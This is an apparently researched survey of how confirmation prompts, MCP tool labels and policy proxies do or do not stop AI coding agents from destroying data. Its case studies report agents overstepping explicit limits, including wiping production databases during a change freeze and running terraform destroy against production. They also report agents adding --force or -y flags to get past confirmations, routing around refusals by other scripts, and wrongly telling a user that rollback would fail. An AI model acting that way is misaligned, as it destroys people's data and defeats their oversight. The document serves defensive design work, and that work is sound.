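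Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old production state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked the archive, and the production state file replaced the one listing the duplicates. When some duplicates proved awkward to remove one at a time, the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it run. The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the automated snapshots.

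Grigorev would probably have approved a harness prompt that showed only `terraform destroy`, since he had already read the proposal and agreed with it. Terraform has its own prompt, which normally appears below a list of everything the command will destroy. That list would have included the course database. But Grigorev's timeline describes the command as auto-approved, which means Terraform didn't prompt him for confirmation either.

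In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent during a declared freeze on changes. Fortune reported that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and afterwards acknowledged in its output that it had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. Nothing in the product appears to have enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and promising a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

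The evidence is thinnest for a deletion in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a since-deleted Reddit post by a developer who reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer had asked the agent to repair software that analysed stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. The agent mistook Windows junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written. At roughly 470 files a second, nobody could have stepped in once the script was running.

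| Case | What the user asked | What ran | Whether a prompt stood in the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No changes without approval during a freeze | Commands that wiped a live database | No enforced prompt reported; the approval rule was an instruction to the agent |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Delete only the duplicates and leave production alone | `terraform destroy`, using the production state file | Claude Code's prompts were off and Terraform's was auto-approved; the user agreed in conversation |
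| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in staging | One `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API | None at Railway; unknown in Cursor |
| Windows project, September 2026 | Repair software and rebuild a test environment | A cleanup script that followed links into live files | Unknown |

Lemkin and Grigorev had both stated the limit that the agent crossed, and the September loss looks like a programming error, so none of these is a clear case of an agent guessing at a vague target. Confirmation prompts therefore have to catch more than the guesses UnderSpecBench measures, including actions an agent takes against a clear instruction.

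### Causes in 290 public reports

Four widely covered cases are too few to show how often a missing prompt contributes to a loss, but Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports that give a broader picture. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

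Of the 290 reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses that had not demonstrably harmed anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined the categories. A report could have several causes, and the harness contributed to 218, the model to 168 and the user to 105.

Most of the model failures are wrong actions, which appear in 130 reports. In 76, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted archived. In 50, it had the right goal but went too far, as when an agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all of the project's code. Prompt injection accounts for only 21 reports, so most of the model failures happened without an attacker.

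Several of the harness and user causes are ways a confirmation prompt can fail. Besides the 77 reports of shell commands getting round rules on built-in tools, 52 reports describe a filter that missed a command's effect. Both failures can let a call through without a prompt, although some of these reports concern reading secrets, and in others the rule was meant to block the call outright, not to ask. In 80 reports, the user had set the harness to approve actions automatically, so no person answered. Another 31 involve prompts that appeared but were hard to interpret.

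One Cursor user, for instance, switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project in a separate action.

Automatic approval appears in about 28% of the reports, but we can't tell whether it makes a loss more likely without knowing how many sessions ran without prompts over the same period. Anthropic's figure of 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions is close, but it covers one product and a later date. Many users turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session, a problem known as approval fatigue.

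Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent data loss, either total (23%) or partial (17%). Another 29% required substantial effort to recover, and 31% were easy to fix. The permanent share may be too high, since people often report a loss before they know whether they can reverse it. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described the loss of PocketOS's database as irretrievable, but the data was recovered within days. Amazon used a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account to restore his database 24 hours after its deletion. Lemkin recovered his data by hand after Replit's agent had told him that a rollback would not work.

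Public reports are biased in other ways too. Developers who refuse a bad command at a prompt have little reason to write about it, so the reports include failures of prompts but almost none of their successes. People post more about serious losses than trivial ones, and more about products with busy public issue trackers. Some harm goes unreported because nobody notices it. The harness's higher count is also hard to compare with the model's, because the counts include the 83 weaknesses and 49 demonstrated attacks, and people who report a flaw in a product are likely to describe a failure of the product.

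The study covers only agents' use of local file systems, so it largely leaves out deletions of data held by a cloud provider, like the one at PocketOS. Its reports also end in March 2026, months before Claude Code made model review the default. The reports are good evidence that calls get past prompts in several distinct ways, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how often this happens. Based on these reports, Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

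### Prompts that belong to one client

The limits of a harness's own prompts matter most when many people in an organisation run different agents against the same services. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, faced this problem when its staff asked for agents that could change records as well as read them. Roe-Meschke and Johnson report in *WriteGuard* that Cloudflare's agents reach 27 internal MCP servers through desktop harnesses such as OpenCode and through long-running background services.

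Roe-Meschke and Johnson decided against relying on prompts in the client, the program on the agent's side of an MCP connection. "Their behavior varies by harness, and users can disable them," they write. In their hypothetical example, an engineer named Joe is running several background agents, and one with a slightly too broad cleanup prompt closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Joe is busy with other work, so a client-side prompt may go unanswered. Roe-Meschke and Johnson have a commercial interest in this argument because Cloudflare now offers its alternative to customers. But the company first built it for its own staff, and differences between harnesses and their defaults support the reasoning.

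The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July recommends, but does not require, that applications present confirmation prompts and that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It words both provisions with "should", its term for a recommendation, rather than "must", its term for a requirement. A harness can therefore meet every requirement of the protocol and still forward a deletion without asking anyone.

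*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) identifies two points at which a person can intervene in an MCP call. The harness can prompt the user before it forwards the call, or the server can request an answer through elicitation, a structured question that the harness relays to the user. Elicitation works only if the harness has declared support for it. Otherwise the server has to decide alone, and the specification gives no guidance on whether it should proceed or refuse. The paper points out that this gap exists even when the harness and the server are both honest. The developers of each can reasonably assume that the other side will ask, and if both do, the user is never prompted.

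### Advisory labels on tools

A harness that prompts only for dangerous MCP tools needs a way to identify them. MCP provides optional labels for this, including `readOnlyHint` for tools that change nothing and `destructiveHint` for tools whose changes may destroy something. Codex relies on these labels for its rule that tools marked destructive always require approval. In a March post, the protocol's maintainers described triggering confirmation prompts as the labels' most common use (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

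The MCP maintainers also explained that the labels cannot guarantee anything, because the server's author writes them and a server could label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. Clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had asked what use a client could make of a label it could not trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers wrote that the labels "aren't enforcement" and advised anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

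Dishonest servers are probably a smaller problem than missing labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined a random sample of 195 working servers, which offered 2,766 tools, and found that 58.8% of the tools had no safety labels. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers), and the remaining server offered no tools.

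The protocol's default is to assume that unlabelled tools can change data and may be destructive. If every client followed this default, a destructive tool without a label would still trigger a prompt. But the maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they apply it. A strict client would also show the same prompt for a harmless search tool as for a tool that drops databases if both were unlabelled.

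Even when a tool has a destructive label, the label does not always reflect a decision about risk. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry in July. Of these, 52.8% had a value for the destructive label but were also labeled read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. Excluding one publisher, the share was 26.0%. The paper concludes that the presence of a field is weak evidence that anyone chose its value.

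Even an accurate label describes the tool, not the particular call. `delete_branch` gets the same label whether it removes an abandoned experiment or the current release branch. The label can make the harness pause, but the user still has to work out from the arguments what will be deleted. According to the maintainers, no MCP client displayed the labels in its approval prompts in March, so a user who saw a prompt might not learn that the server's author considered the tool dangerous.

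### Prompts enforced by the service

One possible remedy is to put the prompt in the service that holds the data. Crane calls for destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a typed volume name, a text message or an email. Since every route ends at the service, the check would apply whichever harness the developer used and whether or not its prompts were on. At PocketOS, the `curl` command would have triggered such a check before it could delete the volume.

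An agent may answer the confirmation prompt itself. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Will Madden, 2026) describes how this happens with command-line database tools. Many require a person's confirmation before deleting data, but accept a flag such as `--force` or `-y` instead so that scripts can run unattended. When an agent runs the command without the flag, the tool stops, often with an error message that includes the flag needed to proceed. An agent trying to finish its task then adds the flag. Madden attributes one loss of 87 tables to this kind of failure. In that case, the user had asked to change a single field, and the project's settings happened to point to the production database.

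Madden leads engineering on Prisma, a widely used database tool, and his post promotes its new version. He admits that older versions printed messages suggesting a command that wipes the database. Since version 6.15, when Prisma detects that an agent is running one of its most destructive commands, it refuses until a person explicitly consents. Madden doesn't think this is enough. In Prisma 8, an agent can still pass `-y` to the command that updates a database, but the flag now accepts only the specific losses listed in the current plan, such as one column or one table. This limits what a mistaken approval can destroy but doesn't ensure that a person gave it. Madden also acknowledges that an agent with the database password can connect without going through Prisma, which runs in front of the database.

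The answer to a confirmation prompt has to come through a channel that the agent has no credentials for. *When Neither Side Confirms* does not count a flag that the model sets itself as confirmation, because the decision has to come from outside the model. By the same standard, typing the volume's name is a poor test. It makes a person slow down and look, but an agent that has found the volume's identifier can usually look up its name with one more request. A code sent to a phone is much harder for an agent to supply. An emailed link is between the two, because some agents can read their user's inbox, and an agent on the developer's machine may be able to use a browser that is already logged in.

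MCP's newest way of asking for confirmation does not prove that a person answered. Since July, a server can interrupt a tool call and return a request for more input, such as a confirmation. According to TinyFish, the client then collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers attached. This lets the server wait to ask until it has worked out what the call would affect. But the server receives the answer from the client, and a carelessly written client could let the model fill it in.

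Requiring a human to answer a confirmation prompt would also stop programs that delete things legitimately. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts have always relied on Railway's API to carry out authenticated requests immediately, and that the API handled the agent's request the same way. A script that removes temporary databases every night runs when nobody is awake to approve each deletion. If the service exempts such scripts by letting their tokens skip the confirmation, an agent that finds one of those tokens on disk can skip it too.

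## Whether people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it

A prompt that reaches a person prevents a mistaken deletion only if it shows what will happen, the person notices the mistake, and the agent follows the answer. When Anthropic explained the design of auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It linked this to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts. But the acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that people have stopped paying attention.

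### What an acceptance rate can show

Suppose that one prompt in a hundred concerns a harmful action. A reviewer who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful ones will accept 99% of prompts, while one who approves everything unread will accept 100%, so the acceptance rate barely distinguishes careful review from none. A 93% acceptance rate would mean that reviewers refused 7% of prompts when only 1% were harmful, so most refusals must have had some other cause, such as a dislike of the agent's approach.

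Harmful actions are probably rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through the company's API as irreversible. The share is likely higher among calls that trigger an approval prompt, since harnesses allow many harmless calls without one, but most prompts must still concern routine work.

People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. The same study found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in. Stepping in can correct a long task that is going wrong, but it comes too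 late to prevent a deletion that takes a single call.

In August, Anthropic reported a newer acceptance figure of 97%, alongside the finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users therefore don't agree to everything, but they may reject a plan because they disagree with its design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch a dangerous step. Measuring that requires showing them dangerous steps.

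### Dangerous commands planted among routine ones

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

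Approval fatigue would produce a fall like that, but so might differences between the testers. Anthropic doesn't say it placed the planted prompt at random, and testers who got through fifty prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Developers guarding their own database would surely do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve about 59%.

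People catch far more harmful commands when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game that one developer based on the approval prompt. Players worked against a clock and knew that some commands were threats (about 34% were). They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of theirs. The commands and the people differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that many people can recognise a destructive command but overlook it at work because almost every earlier prompt was harmless.

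Players also blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, though it normally just deletes old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Software practitioners describe their own habits more favourably than the testers' results suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again.

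People seem to take more care with deletions than with most other requests. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the C drive, prefers to make any justified deletions by hand. But people can only take this extra care if they recognise the request as a deletion. Players of the browser game most often missed the threat in `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. They approved it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's log just above the prompt showed the script sending data to an outside server.

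### Plain descriptions and standing rules

If shell commands are hard to interpret, describing each action in everyday language might solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) described actions this way to 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass, reading private messages, or permanently deleting an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

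Each participant used one of three designs. With per-action approval, they allowed or denied each action the assistant proposed. With automated review, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. These rules then determined whether each action ran, was blocked or led to a prompt.

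| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | Average time spent, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval (34 people) | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review (44 people) | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules (35 people) | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 53.9% reflects people's decisions, not the model's. In the adjusted analysis, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

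Participants who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 about deletion, and then usually agreed when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under this design, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Fifty-six prompts concerned something the participant had said, in answer to questions before the simulated day began, that the assistant should never do. Participants approved 24 of them.

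It is unclear why people with standing rules agreed more readily, because the study did not collect reasons. Having written the rules may have made them feel protected. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but that doesn't explain the result, because the gap with per-action approval was 25.0 points among the randomly assigned participants.

Overreach is a broader category than harm. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which plenty of travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, people using per-action approval blocked about 68% of the overreach. Deleting the timesheet is closer to the losses that coding agents cause. People were told in nontechnical language that the deletion was permanent, yet 35% approved it under per-action approval, as did 36% under automated review and 59% of those whose own rules led to a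 prompt. They may have been more relaxed because no real timesheet was at stake. Even so, people may understand a prompt and still approve an action they never requested.

### Four ways to present the same request

Yan's prompts described only the next action, but an action can be harmful because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an outside auditor to receive only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a normal prompt would not reveal that the file contains the raw rows. Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` went wrong in a similar way, because the agent had swapped the state file earlier in the session.

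Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
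| Exact action | The same, with the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | The exact action, the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked | The facts in the log, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The linked screen added no facts, but it quoted the user's restriction and highlighted the relevant earlier steps. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. Reviewers still had to decide whether that was allowed.

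Participants approved fewer unsafe requests with the linked screen than with the log, and decided about five seconds faster. But the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so organising the facts may not have reduced unsafe approvals. The evidence that supplying the facts helps is stronger. Unsafe approvals were about 31 points lower with the linked screen than with the conventional one, while legitimate approvals were about six points lower.

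The linked screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress too much when data has passed through several files, though 30 decisions are too few to be sure. The summaries in the experiment were always correct, but in a separate test, the monitoring software that would have to produce them identified 107 of 120 violations. The screen can't warn a reviewer about a consequence the software has missed.

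Half the requests were violations, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than most developers do. They were also judging email, shared documents and purchasing, not code. The experiment therefore shows that better information helps people who are already looking for problems, but not how much it would help someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that day.

### Fewer prompts that people can answer

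Informative prompts take longer to read. Based on the median times, a reviewer would spend 28 more minutes on a hundred linked prompts than on a hundred conventional ones. Few developers would accept that, so a harness has to show fewer prompts if its designers want people to read them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further and argues that extra prompts can make an agent less safe. He compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second covers more actions, but its reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve" by the time a malicious action arrives. He calculates that the safest number of prompts is below the maximum, but this result comes from a model of a tiring reviewer, not a study of people.

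Cutting the number of prompts probably isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, automated review reduced the prompts from 18 to 10, and most of the remaining prompts concerned overreach, but people did not block a larger share of the overreach. The evidence for improving the content of prompts is stronger than the evidence for showing fewer of them, although no experiment here has tested prompts that are both rare and informative.

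*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives a good reason to keep some prompts. It argues that some ambiguities come from missing information, which no model can supply, however capable. The request to "clean up old branches" was ambiguous in this way. The paper also reports that 15 of the 21 agent products examined in April asked for approval during a task. Its claim that no deployed system trusts a model alone to judge an action is now out of date, since Claude Code's auto mode does so for most of the actions it reviews, but the argument about missing information doesn't depend on what companies deploy.

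A person can supply this information only if the prompt raises the right question. Soldani advises users to check which files, account or host a command affects, whether it names its target or uses a broad wildcard, and whether they can reverse it. A prompt could display all of this. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't.

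If a developer asked an agent to clear out old test accounts, a conventional prompt would show a `DELETE` statement with a cut-off date, and the developer would have to guess how many accounts it matched. Before asking for approval, a program could run a read-only query with the same conditions and report that the statement would delete 4,200 accounts and 9,000 orders from the production database. A developer who expected to delete about thirty test accounts could then refuse without knowing any SQL.

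A count helps only someone who already expects a particular number, as Grigorev did when the agent reported how many resources it needed to create. The count would still match if the agent had selected the wrong thirty accounts, so the prompt should also name the objects or show a sample. For a request like "cancel my job", the useful details are the job's name and owner.

These details should come from the system that holds the data, because an agent that has misunderstood its target will describe it wrongly. A prompt written by the PocketOS agent might well have repeated its mistake about staging. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues based their screen on recorded events and excluded the agent's account of what it had done. They also recommend checking again if the details of the action change after the review, since otherwise the agent could carry out an action that the person hadn't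 approved.

Even a careful reader can't always tell from a command alone what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use the example of `make clean && make`, which in most projects deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. What it deletes depends on the project's Makefile. In one of their workspaces the command removed only the build folder, and in another it removed the source code and its history.

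The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes, and undoes everything if the approver refuses. Its evaluation used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a protected file, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. When the approver received only predicted effects, harm fell but wrongful blocking did not. According to Soldani, Claude Code can explain a command and its risk before the user approves it, but this explanation is also a prediction because the command hasn't run yet.

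Caper's result supports showing people the observed effects, but it doesn't prove that they would use them well, because its approver is a language model and people can get bored. The method also covers only changes inside the container. It can't delete a hosted database as a trial and then restore the data, so the best available preview is a count or list from the service of what would be deleted.

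An organisation that adopts better prompts can test whether its staff read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many the user catches. Anthropic's experiment did this, and the resulting catch rate measures attention much better than the acceptance rate does. If a planted prompt asks the user to approve a deletion, the harness must discard the command whether or not the user approves it.

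### What an answer settles

Users often give approvals that also cover later commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned prompts off with `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules permit any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. A user who allows all Python programs to stop prompts about a test script has also approved any other Python script, including one that deletes the project.

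Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. A harness that learns from past answers can make this mistake. For example, it might stop asking about deletions of temporary files after a developer has approved forty of them without reading the prompts.

Refusing a request can leave the user even less sure of what the agent will do. One practitioner in the study was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task, and often the user wants this, as when an agent that isn't allowed to open a password file finishes without the password.

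A user who refuses `rm -rf data/` may object to that command or to losing the data by any means, and the agent can't determine which from the refusal alone. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let users rule out an entire approach. Soldani recommends adding a comment that proposes a safer alternative, so that the agent at least has an option the user would accept. But the model can misinterpret a comment, as it can any other instruction. If it then deletes the same folder with a Python script that an existing rule already allows, the user won't see a second prompt.

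## How a proxy enforces rules on tool calls

A user's refusal binds an agent only if a program enforces it on every later attempt. For data held by a service, a proxy can do this even when the user isn't watching.

### Four conditions for a proxy

The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted one computer to serve people both with and without clearance to read secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that an expert panel was most concerned about a user with a valid account who writes a program to get around the machine's controls. A coding agent also has a valid login and writes its own programs, though it seldom has a hostile aim.

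The panel's work gave rise to the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a piece of data. The first three conditions below are the classic requirements for a reference monitor, and a proxy for tool calls needs the fourth as well:

1. Every call that could affect the protected data passes through it.
2. The agent cannot alter it, its policy or its records.
3. It is small and simple enough for people to verify.
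4. It has the information that its rules need.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the first requirement "complete mediation" in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) excerpts in the course slides *Principles*. They said a system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were wary of reusing the answer to an earlier check, because permissions can change. A "don't ask again" rule in a harness reuses an answer in this way. Mediation is incomplete if the agent can reach the data without going through the proxy. For example, a proxy that handled only MCP calls would not have received the `curl` command that deleted PocketOS's database.

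The agent may also be able to bypass the proxy. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, explains that the user installs an MCP proxy by editing the file that lists the client's servers and replacing the real servers with the proxy. An agent that can write to that file could restore the original servers. To prevent this, an organisation has to block the agent's access to the proxy's settings and make the servers accept requests only from the proxy.

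A protection mechanism should be simple because its flaws are hard to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a flaw that lets improper requests through causes no trouble in normal use, since normal users don't make such requests. Someone has to find it by inspecting the code, and attacking the system is a poor substitute. According to Anderson, when a team of testers fails to break in, the only conclusion is that the system's security is unknown.

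Missing information is also easy to overlook, because a proxy can still return a decision without it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) guarantee that their system stops every action its policy forbids, but only if it has complete mediation. The guarantee also depends on "faithful observation", which means that the facts supplied to the policy correctly describe the actions, events and identities involved.

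In an example from Ntousakis, GitHub's MCP server uses one tool, `get_file_contents`, to read both public and private repositories, so a proxy can't tell from the tool's name alone whether a rule about private data applies. Either the tool has to report which kind of repository it read, or its developer has to replace it with a separate tool for each kind.

Anderson also warned that security added to a finished system has little chance of working. A proxy is usually added this way. A rule for one route to a database is quick to write, but the other routes stay open until somebody finds and closes them.

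### The path of a tool call

A proxy in front of an MCP server can start applying its policy when an agent connects and sends a `tools/list` message to find out which tools are available. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial proxy, AgentCore Gateway, that omits from the list any tool the policy would always refuse. The model then has no description of that tool and is unlikely to call it.

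To delete some customers, the agent sends a `tools/call` message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_customers",
    "arguments": {
      "database": "production",
      "where": "email LIKE '%test%'"
    }
  }
}
```

The proxy first identifies the caller. The tool's name and arguments don't prove who sent them, so the proxy relies on a credential sent with the message, such as a signed token from the company's login system. AWS points out that the model writes the arguments and may get them wrong, but it can't alter a signed token. FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, accepts a certificate, a login token or an API key, and rejects any request whose credential it can't verify.

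Next, the proxy reads the tool's name and arguments. The July version of MCP requires HTTP requests to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Ordinary network equipment can therefore distinguish a deletion tool from a search tool without parsing the message. To enforce a rule about how much a call would delete, the proxy still has to read the arguments.

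The proxy then evaluates its policy, which may depend on facts that aren't in the message. In this example, the message contains a filter but no number of rows, so the proxy has to run a read-only query to count the matching rows.

Depending on the result, the proxy forwards the call to the server, refuses it, or holds it until a person answers a confirmation prompt. That person can be as inattentive as someone answering any other prompt. But the agent's user can't switch this prompt off in the harness, and the organisation can send it to someone else, such as the database's owner.

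When the proxy refuses a call, it needs to give the agent a reason, or the agent may keep trying variations. FORGE returns an explanation and, where possible, a suggestion. This can help the agent complete its task in an acceptable way, but it can also lead to a workaround. For example, an agent told "limit: 500 rows" may split a large deletion into smaller ones.

Finally, the proxy records the call and its outcome. It can write the entry late if people will only read the log afterwards, but if later decisions depend on the log, a missing or late entry can cause a wrong decision.

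### A policy that refuses by default

AgentCore Gateway's policies use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. A short policy for the customer database, in simplified Cedar, might be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"list_customers", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"delete_customers", resource)
when { context.matched_rows <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"drop_table", resource);
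```

The first rule lets any authenticated caller list customers. The second allows a deletion that matches at most 500 rows, according to the proxy's count from the database. Cedar refuses any call that no `permit` rule covers, so this policy would block `drop_table` even without the third rule, a `forbid`. But if a colleague later adds a rule that permits every action by mistake, the third rule will still block `drop_table`, because `forbid` overrides `permit`.

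Cedar can only allow or deny a call. A company that wants a person to review large deletions can configure its proxy to hold calls that exceed the row limit and refuse any other call the policy denies.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing requests by default because omissions in the rules are then easier to notice. A missing permission makes the system refuse a legitimate request, and somebody soon complains, whereas a missing prohibition lets an improper request through, perhaps unnoticed. They credited the principle to E. Glaser, who later chaired the Air Force panel. The drawback for an agent's proxy is that every new tool stays unusable until someone writes a rule for it.

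Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so a policy can be analysed mathematically before it is used. In an AWS example, this analysis catches a rule that could never allow anything because it requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, adding a condition to an exception permits orders that the old version refused, although the change looks like a restriction.

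This analysis helps most when a language model has drafted the policy from a description in ordinary language, as AgentCore allows. It can't show that 500 is a sensible limit. Palumbo and colleagues say their system will permit an unsafe action if the policy permits it.

### Labelling tools by risk

The example policy names each tool. An organisation with hundreds of tools may prefer to write one rule for all deletions, but the proxy then needs a label for each tool. MCP servers often supply meaningless labels or none at all. The proxy's operator can assign better ones by hand, as Ntousakis proposes, or use a model.

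Yan built a proxy that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to label tools. When the proxy receives the list of tools, it sends the model each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The model labels what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment. The proxy stores these labels. At each call, it looks up the matching rules and allows the call, asks the user or blocks it. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If the model's answer is invalid or uncertain, the proxy asks the user.

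To check the model's labels, three people independently labelled 120 tools from a collection of 538. Yan used 20 of these to refine the instructions and the other 100 as a test. The model's label for the main action matched the human label for 90.0% of the test tools, and its full set of action labels matched exactly for 69.0%. Full matches were less common because many tools can do more than one thing, and the model often omitted or added a secondary action. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so accuracy on a typical collection would probably be higher.

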